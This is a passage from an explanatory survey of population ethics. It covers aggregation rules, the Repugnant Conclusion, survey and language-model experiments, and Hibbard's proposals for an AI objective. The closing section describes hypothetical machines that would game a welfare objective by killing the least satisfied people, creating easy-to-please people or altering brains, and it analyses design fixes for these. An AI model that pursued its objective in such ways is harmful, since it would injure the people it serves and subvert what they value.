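All of this is possible if we drop an axiom he calls Monotonicity for the Addition of Zero Well-being. It applies when we add one person at welfare 0 to a population of people with good lives. The axiom requires that some increase in everyone else's welfare would be large enough to keep the result from being worse than before. Sakamoto's rule drops the axiom entirely. In its simplest form, it is

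value = f(w₁ + … + wₙ) + (w₁ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

where f increases with the total but never goes above some ceiling. The second term is the geometric mean, which counts as zero if anyone's welfare is zero or lower. If the ceiling is 1, people at 0.1 are never worth more than 1.1 together, so they can't match a population at 10.

Under this rule, a trillion people at welfare 10 have a value of about 11. If we add one person at 0, the geometric mean becomes 0 and the value falls to about 1, which is less than the value of one person living alone at 5. Raising the trillion people's welfare to a million each wouldn't help. The rule also violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, because adding one slightly bad life to this population lowers the value by more than any number of excellent lives can make up for.

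Sakamoto shows that dropping continuity instead allows one to keep the axiom about zero. His rule for this case compares negative welfare first and uses happiness only to break ties, so one slightly bad life again outweighs any amount of happiness. He calls both results unacceptable. They show that a rule can avoid the two conclusions together, but only by creating another problem.

### Giving up Quality

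Defenders of the total view already reject Quality. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, argues that a closely related condition in Arrhenius's third theorem is less secure than the condition against sadism. The total view is a serious theory with many supporters, and we have specific reasons to distrust our intuitions about enormous numbers of barely good lives. The other conditions can also serve as premises in an argument against Quality, but one could argue the same way against any condition on the list, so this argument has force only if some conditions are more convincing than others.

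Arrhenius raises the possibility that the theorems undermine moral beliefs in general, because they show that some of our most carefully considered ones are false. Moberger replies by comparing this to a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. It is reasonable to expect each ticket to lose, and although one of those expectations must be wrong, nobody concludes that we are bad at predicting which tickets will lose. Similarly, a general principle about all possible populations could have a few strange exceptions without making our judgements about ordinary cases unreliable.

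Budolfson and Spears argue more directly for giving up the condition. They prove that the total, average and variable-value views all imply a repugnant result once there are other people whom the choice doesn't affect. For example, suppose 1,000 people live at −10, and we can add either ten people at 100 or 9,000 people at 0.1. The average view favors adding the 9,000, because that raises average welfare to −0.91, while adding the ten raises it only to about −8.9.

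| Option | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 at 100 | −9,000 | −8.9 |
| Add 9,000 at 0.1 | −9,100 | −0.9 |

Here the average view ranks adding the barely good lives above adding the excellent lives, and the total view ranks them the other way round. The average view would still rank adding the barely good lives higher if five people at −100 were added along with them, so it also implies a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

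The unaffected people don't need to be miserable. Suppose a million of them have welfare of 0.05. Adding ten excellent lives barely changes the average, but adding enough people at 0.1 almost doubles the average and makes the population much larger. Any rule that responds to large numbers in roughly this way will prefer the second addition. Maximin and rank-discounted rules don't, because they can give a few badly off people more weight than everyone else combined. Budolfson and Spears show that these rules imply an extended version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion instead. They infer that no plausible rule avoids repugnance altogether, so repugnance can't count against any particular rule.

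Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors (2021) reach a similar verdict about method in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, a statement published in *Utilitas*. They hold that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is "not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate ...". This is weaker than a rejection of Quality, which is how Moberger treats it, because someone can think that a theory doesn't have to avoid the conclusion and still hope that the best theory does. The signatories include Asheim and Zuber, who designed a rule to escape the conclusion, and MacAskill, who later developed another.

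Critics can answer that the proof concerns a different conclusion from the original one. The original conclusion compares two whole worlds, one excellent and one drab. The new result requires only that adding drab lives be better given some background population, which we may choose. A rule can imply this without ever ranking the drab world above the excellent one. The first example also depends on the average view treating mildly good lives as a remedy for other people's misery, which was already a reason to reject that view.

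Budolfson and Spears respond that the real source of repugnance may be any trade in which a large enough quantity of something slight outweighs something important. Every plausible rule permits some trades of that kind, but the category is so broad that it hides differences in severity. Knutsson likewise complains that saying every view has counterintuitive implications makes the total view's implications easier to accept. The proof is a good reason not to reject the total view merely for implying something repugnant, but it doesn't show that all the rules are equally repugnant.

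## Whether people unaffected by a choice may change its ranking

Budolfson and Spears's proof relies on people the choice does not affect. The total view and critical-level rules are separable, so the rankings they produce do not depend on those people.

People unaffected by a choice can change its ranking on the average view. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live at welfare level 5 and affect nobody else. If everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 4.9, having the child makes the outcome better. If archaeologists discover that ancient people lived better than anyone thought, and the average is really 5.1, having the child makes the outcome worse. According to Tarsney and colleagues, Jeff McMahan first raised this objection in 1981. Parfit added the example of the ancient Egyptians, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether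 to have children". Variable-value and rank-discounted rules face the same objection.

### In defence of looking at the whole

In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) defends averaging as a measure of how a population is doing collectively. A high average shows that the population in general is doing well, whereas a huge total might only mean that very many people have lives barely worth living. Grill points out that we hope our grandchildren's generation will be happy but don't usually hope it will be large.

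Suppose we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, then learn that the population that year will be twice what we expected. Grill does not find it implausible that the benefit is now worth half as much. But he rejects the same reasoning for people alive today, because he thinks their welfare matters in its own right. This distinction is hard to maintain, since the beneficiary will be alive in 2207 and will gain just as much from the money however many other people there are.

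A better defence appeals to relationships between people. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of an egalitarian who cares about inequality between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Such an egalitarian might think it bad to create someone whose life would be slightly positive but much worse than the lives of the rest of the community. This view is not separable, but the people who affect its ranking have some connection with the newcomer, unlike the Egyptians.

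MacAskill says that the Saturation View also departs from separability, but in a more limited way than its rivals, since only similar experiences reduce the value of a new one. An Egyptian farmer's life might therefore barely affect the value of a modern child's. But enough similar lives in a distant galaxy would still affect that value, even if nobody here could ever find out about them.

### The convergence theorem

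Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average view becomes much more like a separable rule when many people are unaffected by the choice. They call these people the background population. Strictly, it consists of the lives at each welfare level that will exist whatever we choose, even if our choice changes who lives them.

Suppose the background contains N people with an average welfare of c, and an option adds n people with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ. The overall average is then

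c + [(w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)] / (N + n)

The part in square brackets is the option's value under a critical-level rule with the level set at c. If the background population N is large enough compared with the number of people any option adds, N + n is almost the same for every option, so the average view ranks one option above another whenever the critical-level rule does.

We can test this by adding background people at welfare 2 to the three futures. With a critical level of 2, A is worth 60, B 70 and C 60. The table shows the overall average in each case.

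| People in the background, all at 2 | A: 10 at 8 | B: 10 at 8, 10 at 3 | C: 30 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.33 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.059 | 2.069 | 2.058 |

A and B tie when the background has 50 people, and B ranks higher when it has more. The theorem doesn't determine how the average view ranks A and C, because the critical-level rule counts them as equally good. On the average view, A stays ahead of C, but its lead shrinks as the background grows.

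On the average view, the ranking depends on the background people's welfare as well as their number. If they live at 0 and there are more than 90 of them, the average view ranks the futures C, B, A, as the total view does. If they live at 5, A comes first however many there are. The ten extra people in B have the same lives in every case, but whether adding them is an improvement depends on people the choice doesn't affect.

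As the background population grows, variable-value rules converge on the same critical-level rule, because they behave like the average view once their multiplier is near its ceiling. No single background size is large enough for every such rule, since the multiplier could rise almost in proportion to the population up to any size before leveling off. With the earlier multiplier, which approaches 10, B overtakes A when the background reaches 49 people.

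Under rank-discounted rules, by contrast, background people who are all at 2 don't change the order of A, B and C. They come first in the line from worst off to best off, so they reduce the weight of everyone in the three futures by the same factor. But background people who are well off can change a ranking. Suppose 100 people live at 100 and β is 0.9. The simple rank-discounted rule then ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes last in the line and gets almost no weight.

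In the same population, adding one person at 99 makes things worse by more than any number of additional people at 1,000 could offset. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion, and it seems crazy to them. A rank-discounted rule can avoid it if its weights level off above zero. With a large background population, such a rule converges on the total view, provided that nobody we add is worse off than the worst-off person in the background.

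### Counting animals and the dead

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on who counts as part of the background. About 100 billion people have ever lived, more than ten times the number alive now. Including animals would make the background far larger. In the 2022 version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago, and that each lived for about ten years, which gives roughly 660 quadrillion past mammals. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives about 500 quintillion.

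One could give animals less weight because their minds are simpler. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice. If we treat every other mammal as a mouse, and weight each life by its length and number of cortical neurons, past mammals still have the same total weight as 23 trillion people. Avoiding a large background population therefore requires leaving animals out or giving them much less weight than this.

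Most of these animals lived short lives, so their average welfare is probably close to zero. If they count, the average view will agree with the total view about many real choices, including many that add people with lives barely worth living. Someone who adopted averaging to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would then lose much of its practical advantage. Tarsney and Thomas think the average may well be slightly negative, in which case adding bad lives that are slightly less bad than the average would count as an improvement. If the universe also contains large alien civilisations, the critical level depends on how well they live, which nobody knows.

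A rule whose rankings depend on the background population also lets other people manipulate those who follow it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. We would then have to behave almost as if we accepted the total view ourselves. We couldn't do the same to them, because adding lives here wouldn't change how they rank their own options.

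### Averaging over fewer people

A defender of the average view might count only people whom our actions could still affect. This would exclude the Egyptians, but it can create conflict between people with the same values. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, the first of two agents must create either one person at welfare level 0, who will die before the second agent acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. The second agent must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Both agents want the highest average, but each counts only people who are alive at or after the time of their own choice.

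If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average by the first agent's count is 3. If the first agent instead creates the person at −1, the second has to count that life and creates the three people at 5, so the average is 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the person at −1, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

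Grill's sum of averages view also makes the Egyptians irrelevant. It adds up the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each year, so the value of future B depends on when people are born. If all twenty are born in the same year, B is worth 5.5 and A is better, at 8. If the ten people at 3 are born a year after the others, B is worth 8 + 3 = 11 and is better than A.

Grill groups people by year of birth because other groupings can reward early death. Suppose we grouped them by year of death. One person with a welfare of 10 dies this year, and two people with a welfare of 90 each die next year, so the yearly averages add up to 10 + 90 = 100. If one of those two dies a year early and so has a welfare of 80, this year's average rises to 45, next year's stays at 90, and the total rises to 135.

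Adding up yearly averages also makes the survival of humanity valuable. It also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which 5 billion years at an average welfare of 1 are worth as much as 5 million years at an average of 1,000. Grill accepts this ranking but doesn't find it repugnant. He applies his view only to future lives worth living, and thinks we need some other way to value existing people and bad lives.

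Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born in the same year doesn't make two lives relevant to each other. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to ask how the Egyptians were faring. If animals count, a couple might have to delay conceiving to avoid a year when billions of cicadas hatch. Relativity adds another difficulty, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two births in distant galaxies happened in the same year.

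Grouping people by their relationships instead of their birth years wouldn't work either. A long chain of people who each knew the next may connect you to an ancient Egyptian, but that doesn't make the two of you relevant to each other. So we can't divide humanity into separate groups that put everyone with exactly the people who are relevant to them. These objections, and the earlier case of Bob's frozen embryo, in which Grill's view favours an outcome that is worse for everyone, leave little reason to prefer his view to either the average or the total.

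### From the average view to egoism

The more people there are, the less anyone can do to change average welfare. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Christian Tarsney argues that this makes an average utilitarian behave selfishly once we take into account uncertainty about solipsism, the hypothesis that only I exist and am imagining everyone else. If solipsism were true, a benefit to me would raise average welfare by its full amount.

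Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian called Ava, who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She believes that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can either take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

| Option | Gain in average if others exist | Gain in average if only Ava exists | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
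| Help the others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Ava is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times as much good. But helping herself would raise expected average welfare about a thousand times as much, so she should help herself if that is what she maximises. In general, she should then give her own interests about a billion times as much weight as anyone else's. The total view doesn't imply this, because a unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total however many people exist. The convergence theorem doesn't avoid the result, because there is no background population if Ava is alone.

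The argument works only if the probability of solipsism isn't absurdly small. Tarsney suggests that we should be at most 90% confident that our ordinary picture of reality is basically right. If it is wrong, we should be at most 90% confident that the truth is something nobody has thought of. That leaves at least 1% for the known alternatives, and solipsism doesn't seem millions of times less likely than the others. These figures are rough, but Ava's choice would be the same for any probability of solipsism above about one in a trillion.

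Variable-value rules reduce the effect but don't remove it. If the multiplier levels off at a billion times its value for one person, and there are 10²² beings with welfare, someone like Ava should still give herself 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else. Rank-discounting makes the effect larger, because the only person in a solipsistic universe is also the worst-off. Even if β is 0.999999999999777, the minimum from Spears and Stefánsson's calibration, a being ranked above 10¹⁷ others has a weight of less than 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰.

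Ignoring very small probabilities would not stop the argument, because solipsism is only an extreme case. Suppose an average utilitarian thinks there is a 99% chance that the universe will eventually have contained 10⁵⁰ beings with welfare, and a 1% chance that it will have contained only 10²⁰. The same benefit raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe. She should therefore act almost entirely on the assumption that the universe is small, although she is nearly sure that it isn't, and 1% is too large to ignore.

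The more promising reply is to give up maximising the expected average. Dividing expected total welfare by expected population, as Thomas has suggested, tells Ava to help the others. However, this rule can choose an option that is certain to produce a lower average. Suppose a fair coin decides what each of two options will produce:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 |
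| Second | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 |

The second option has the higher average however the coin lands. But the first scores 95/5 = 19 when its expected total is divided by its expected population, while the second scores 60/5 = 12. An average utilitarian must therefore accept this ranking, accept Ava's selfishness, or find another rule for risky choices.

The total view has its own difficulty, which is that it can rank a tiny chance of an enormous population above a certain but smaller benefit. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that if we avoid this, even events in ancient Egypt can change which gamble is better. Suppose we avoid it by having value rise in step with total welfare up to 1,000 units and hardly at all after that. In an otherwise empty universe, a 5% chance of adding 1,000 units is worth 50, which is better than a certain gain of 20. If distant people already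 have 990 units between them, the certain gain is worth about 10 and the gamble only about 0.5.

Defenders of the total view who limit value in this way therefore face a form of the Egyptology objection too. But on their view the Egyptians can affect only choices between gambles, whereas on the average view the Egyptians can affect whether it is better to have a child even when we know exactly how the child's life will go.

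## What people and language models judge in population cases

Philosophers test rules for ranking populations mostly against their own judgements about cases, but a few researchers have asked other people for theirs. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in the United States. Most used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neither good nor bad) to 100 (the greatest bliss imaginable).

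### Is it good to create a happy person?

In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people at happiness level 0 and rated how one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding a person at 100 and 3.08 for adding one at −100. Participants therefore thought creating a happy person was good, and about as good as creating a miserable one was bad.

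A second experiment, with 369 people, found the same symmetry. It also found stronger reactions to adding someone to an empty world (5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for a miserable one) than to adding someone to a world with ten billion people at 0 (4.74 and 3.14). The average view and variable-value views would predict that difference, but the total view would not.

Few people seem to share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, asked whether a possible child's quality of life matters to a couple deciding whether to have another child. According to Caviola and colleagues, nearly 75% of participants thought a life full of happiness and a life full of suffering would both be morally relevant, while 15% thought only a life full of suffering would be. This result is weaker evidence against the procreation asymmetry than it looks,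 because soft person-affecting views also let a child's happiness matter without requiring anyone to have the child.

Stijn Bruers, one of two experts who evaluated the nine experiments for The Unjournal, is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. According to David Reinstein's summary of the evaluations, Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which other populations are available. More people might accept the asymmetry if they saw that it could help avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

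### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

Caviola and colleagues described to participants a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if someone is torturing them. On average, participants said 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. A separate group said how much of each person's life would have to be happy, and their answer was 75%.

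Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so in a later experiment the researchers told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally intense. The average requirement fell to 62% for populations and 60% for lives. The most common answer was 51%, which is what adding up welfare would give, so many participants weighed happiness and suffering equally.

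Another experiment varied the intensity of happiness and suffering. If "mild" means 1 point on the scale and "extreme" means 100, adding up welfare requires about 1% of people to be happy when the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, and about 99% in the reverse case. Participants' average answers were 62% and 82%, which differ in the same direction but by far less.

Bruers suspects that the question's wording also affected the answers. The researchers asked what would make a world positive overall, but not what would make it negative. Someone might say that a world is positive if at least 62% of people are happy and negative if at least 62% are unhappy. That person would weigh happiness and suffering equally and treat the worlds in between as neither positive nor negative, which looks more like an incomplete ranking than extra concern about suffering.

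People demand more happiness when they imagine creating the world themselves. When researchers asked participants whether they would press a button to create a world, they required an average of about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group. In an older pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, 14 people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused to press it, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. These answers may reflect a reluctance to cause harm rather than a view about which outcome is better.

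### Trading numbers against average welfare

Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between a population of 4,000 people at welfare level 60 and one of 6,000 people at level 40. Participants strongly preferred the smaller population, although total welfare is the same in both. Only 35% could work out the total for either population, but those who answered the arithmetic questions correctly had the same preference.

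In a further experiment, 461 participants compared a population of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with larger, less happy populations. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. A rating above 4 meant that the participant favoured the larger population.

| Larger population | Its total, relative to 1,000 at 100 | First reaction | After reflection |
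|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection raised every rating, but participants still preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion at 50. Lives at 50 are far better than lives barely worth living, so these participants rejected more than the Repugnant Conclusion. The researchers recruited 622 people and excluded 159 for misreading level 0. Most of the 159 took it to mean extreme unhappiness, which would make a life at 50 only middling. The results were similar with all 159 included.

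In one experiment, 482 people compared two civilisations. The first had 1,000 people at a welfare level of −100, and the second had 1,000 at −100 and another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to think it would be better for the second to exist, even though it contains nearly twice as much suffering. Reflection weakened this preference only slightly. The average view implies the same ranking, which philosophers usually treat as a decisive objection to the view.

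When the researchers asked in general terms, participants said it was bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they would be less unhappy than average. About 35% of those who judged unhappy populations said this after favouring the higher average in the concrete cases. The researchers suggest that participants may have compared the two civilisations as wholes, without thinking of one as the other plus a thousand more unhappy people.

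Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When the second thousand people were at 10 or −10, 40% of participants chose the strongest answer in favour of the higher average, and 7% chose the strongest answer in favour of the better total. The Unjournal's other evaluator, who is anonymous, objects that the average of such different positions may not be anybody's view.

### A British experiment on health

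No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments. Reinstein looked for follow-up work and found none, but missed a related British experiment. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asked 115 adults to divide resources between two groups whose health could range from 0, the worst they could imagine, to 100, the best. In 12 of the 22 rounds, the second group did not yet exist, and participants could either create it or spend everything on the first. Across all participants, they created it in 769 of these 1,380 rounds. Six people never created it, and 19 always did.

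The researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices and kept the 79 people for whom it worked better than chance:

value = n^β × (h − c)

Here n is the number of people, c is a critical level, and h is the level that would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. When β is 1, the value grows in proportion to the population, as a total does. When β is 0, only the level matters, as with an average. The estimate of β was 1 for 63% of participants, 0 for 22%, and in between for the rest. About 54% had a critical level above zero, and the average among them was 19.

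These figures don't show that most people accept the total view, because nearly all the participants cared so much about inequality that h was close to the health of the worst-off person. For someone with the median aversion to inequality, a β of 1 and a critical level of 0, three people at 40, 50 and 60 have a value of about 124. Adding a fourth person at 10 raises the sum from 150 to 160 but reduces the value to about 42.

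The critical levels are also hard to interpret, because 0 on this scale is the worst imaginable health, not a neutral life. A critical level of 19 might just be the point at which a participant thinks life becomes worth living. Allanson and Robson calculate that 53% of the 79 would reject the Repugnant Conclusion if the large population lived at level 1. But they derived this figure from the formula without asking anyone, and a life at level 1 may be well below the point where life is worth living.

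### Language models

The main benchmarks of utilitarian judgement in language models keep the population fixed. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the nine statements in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists developed for people. They varied the instructions and reversed the scale to reduce the effect of wording.

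Some of the statements concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could greatly help others. Others concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die so that more can live. Ordinary people average 3.65 on beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. Most models were more opposed to instrumental harm than people are, with averages of 2.04 for GPT-4 and 1.53 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On beneficence, the models' averages ranged from 3.13 for Claude 3 Opus to 6.14 for Gemma 1.1 7B, and small models tended to agree most with the statements. All of these models are now old, and agreeing that we should help strangers impartially is compatible with both the total view and the average view.

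Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models distribute tasks among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. They treated each task received as a work opportunity and therefore as welfare. Each model's score was a measure of how equally it distributed the tasks, multiplied by the recipients' success relative to cost. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored highest among the models, at 30.13, and GPT-5-High lowest, at 17.97. A rule that always gave the next task to the recipient that had received the fewest scored 36.46.

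Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency, because they put productivity ahead of equality. But if receiving a task counts as welfare, total welfare depends on how many tasks a model hands out, not on who gets them, so favouring able recipients increases output but not welfare. Because there are always 12 recipients, the experiment also cannot distinguish a preference for higher total welfare from a preference for higher average welfare.

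A limited search found no test in which language models choose between populations of different sizes. The closest evidence is in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that models' answers agreed most when one answer had a clear numerical advantage, and less when the choice required comparing the value of different kinds of lives.

Even with such a test, it might be hard to attribute an aggregation rule to a model. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that larger models have more coherent preferences, which a utility function can represent. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered each sequence from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often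 than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the sequences without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54.1% and 74.3%.

The standard is strict because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. Ajavi and colleagues also left out 92 outcomes in which they could vary only a quantity, so their results show little about how models respond to the number of people affected.

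### Can we trust judgements about huge numbers?

Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for utilitarianism or for the intuitions. There is evidence against our intuitions about large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite a survey in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another study, participants preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 900. They put the proportion saved ahead of the number saved, and the same habit could make average welfare seem more important than total welfare.

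One of the nine experiments provides similar evidence. In it, 789 people chose between two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other, in which everyone was equally well off. The researchers told them that neither would suffer from crowding or shortages. Ratings above 4 again favour the larger population.

| Sizes compared | Happy people | Neutral people | Unhappy people |
|---|---|---|---|
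| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred one billion happy people to ten billion happy people. But they also disliked very large neutral populations, so their reason may have had little to do with welfare. Subtracting the neutral rating from the happy one roughly measures how much the happiness itself mattered to them. This difference falls from 0.47 in the first row to 0.23 in the last, even though the last row involves a million times as much happiness. For unhappy people, the difference shrinks from 1.61 to 1.16.

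An evolutionary debunking argument goes further and tries to explain a belief by a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Our ancestors lived in small groups and never chose between populations of billions, so natural selection could not have favoured accurate judgements about such choices. Caviola and colleagues suggest that giving suffering extra weight may also have an evolutionary explanation, since failing to avoid a danger can be fatal, while missing a pleasure rarely is. They also suspect that people judge a population as if it were a single life, which would mean ignoring its size. The nearly identical answers about happy people and happy time fit that explanation.

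However, every theory rests on intuitions. Defenders of the total view rely on the judgement that a life at welfare level 1 is better than no life, and evolution is no more likely to have made that judgement accurate. They can reply that we understand cases with one or two people much better than cases with billions. But the total view implies that the ten-billionth life adds as much as the first, and cases with one or two people can't establish that. Calling participants insensitive to numbers also assumes that numbers should affect their answers more than they do, which a supporter of the average view would deny.

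Contradictory answers are better evidence of error, because we can recognise a contradiction without assuming a particular rule. The participants who said it was bad to add unhappy people, but preferred the civilisation with more of them, must be wrong in at least one of those judgements. Reflective answers alone do not settle which judgements to keep. After reflection, participants still preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion at 50, which counts against the total view. But those who reflected also still preferred the civilisation with an extra thousand people at −90, so anyone who relies on the first judgement needs a reason to reject the second.

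## Whose welfare a machine's objective should include

A powerful machine that ranked outcomes by total or average welfare could bring about the population it ranked highest, by creating people or getting rid of them, whereas the participants in those experiments could only compare populations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that can redistribute consumption freely and control how many people there are. If it maximises the sum of people's utility, it produces the vast population of the Repugnant Conclusion. If it maximises the average, it keeps the population small, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

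A designer therefore has to decide whose welfare counts and how to combine it. A few researchers have worked out detailed answers, but so far only as theoretical designs.

### An average over people alive now

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work between two machines. One only observes. It learns a model of the world, including the people in it, partly from conversations that separate assistant programs hold with one person each. The other machine uses this model to choose actions. For each future it could bring about, it asks the model of each person to score that future from 0 to 1, and the models of parents or guardians answer for young children. It then averages the scores:

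value = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here u₁ is the first person's score, and the n people are the members of a set called D.

These scores measure how much someone values a future, whether for selfish or altruistic reasons, rather than that person's welfare, so they are closer to a utility function. Zero is the lowest possible score, not a neutral life. Hibbard acknowledges that there is no rigorous basis for adding such numbers. But a machine that couldn't combine different people's values would have to serve one person, making that person a dictator. Limiting everyone's scores to the same range gives each person the same maximum influence, like one vote each.

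Suppose D contains three people, who give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| What happens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All three live | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| The third dies and leaves D | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| The third dies and stays in D at zero | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| All three live, and D gains a new, fully satisfied person | 2.8 | 0.7 |

If people left D when they died, the machine could raise the average by killing the least satisfied. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead in D with a score of zero, so that the third person's death lowers the average.

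He also limits D to people who are alive when the machine starts to act. Otherwise the machine could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. With 97 fully satisfied newcomers, the average would be 0.97 even if the satisfaction of all three original people fell to zero. A machine that maximised the sum would have an even stronger incentive to create such people.

Once D is fixed, the sum and the average rank outcomes the same way, as they do for any fixed population. Future people still count to the extent that the members of D care about them, so the design is not a form of presentism.

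A drawback of scoring death at zero, the bottom of the scale, is that death never counts as better than living through even the worst possible future. The average is higher if someone in agony who scores 0.1 stays alive, even if they want to die.

### Judging the future by present values

A machine can also raise people's scores by changing the people. In 2001 Hibbard proposed rewarding a machine when people looked and sounded happy. He later recognised that such a machine might alter people so that they always looked and sounded happy.

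Suppose the machine could operate on the third person's brain to make him delighted with everything. If his future self scored that future, he would give it a 1, and the average would rise to 0.9. Hibbard's machine instead shows the future to a model of the man as he is now, who can explore it in an interactive simulation. If he is horrified and scores it 0.05, the average falls to about 0.58, so the machine has no reason to perform the operation.

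This protection depends on how well people can judge a life by exploring a simulation of it. Hibbard admits that this is less accurate than living the life, but expects most people would recognise a catastrophe. He also acknowledges that the design is very intrusive, since the machine has to observe everyone closely enough to predict their answers.

### Helping the least satisfied

A simple average treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable whoever receives it. Hibbard considers replacing it with the lowest score in D, an idea he takes from John Rawls, who thought that inequalities should benefit the least well off. He rejects this partly as politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies don't help only their least contented members. The rule also fails if someone is inconsolable, because all futures are equally good under it if one person scores every future at zero.

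Death causes further trouble for the minimum rule. In the example, the lowest score is the third person's 0.1. A designer could treat that person's death in several ways:

- Count the death as zero. The lowest score is then zero whatever happens to the other two, so the machine has no reason to help them or to avoid harming them.
- Keep the last score of 0.1. The lowest score can then never rise above 0.1.
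- Remove the person from D. The lowest score jumps to 0.8, which rewards the machine for killing.
- Assign a higher score, such as 0.5. The lowest score rises to 0.5, which also rewards killing.

Hibbard compromises by averaging f(u) instead of u, where f is a concave function that rises ever more slowly as the score u increases. If f(u) = u(3 − u)/2, for example, raising the third person from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising the second from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. The machine therefore favours the less satisfied person without ignoring the others, much as a progressive tax system does.

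The choice of f determines how much protection a minority gets, but the theory doesn't specify which f to use. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard calls the function "a hack" and says there seem to be no good theoretical answers to the problem of combining people's values.

### Updating the list

A fixed list of people with fixed values goes out of date. Hibbard asks whether we would want our own world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. Also, if the dead count as zero and nobody new joins the list, the value of every future falls to zero once the last original member dies, however well later generations live.

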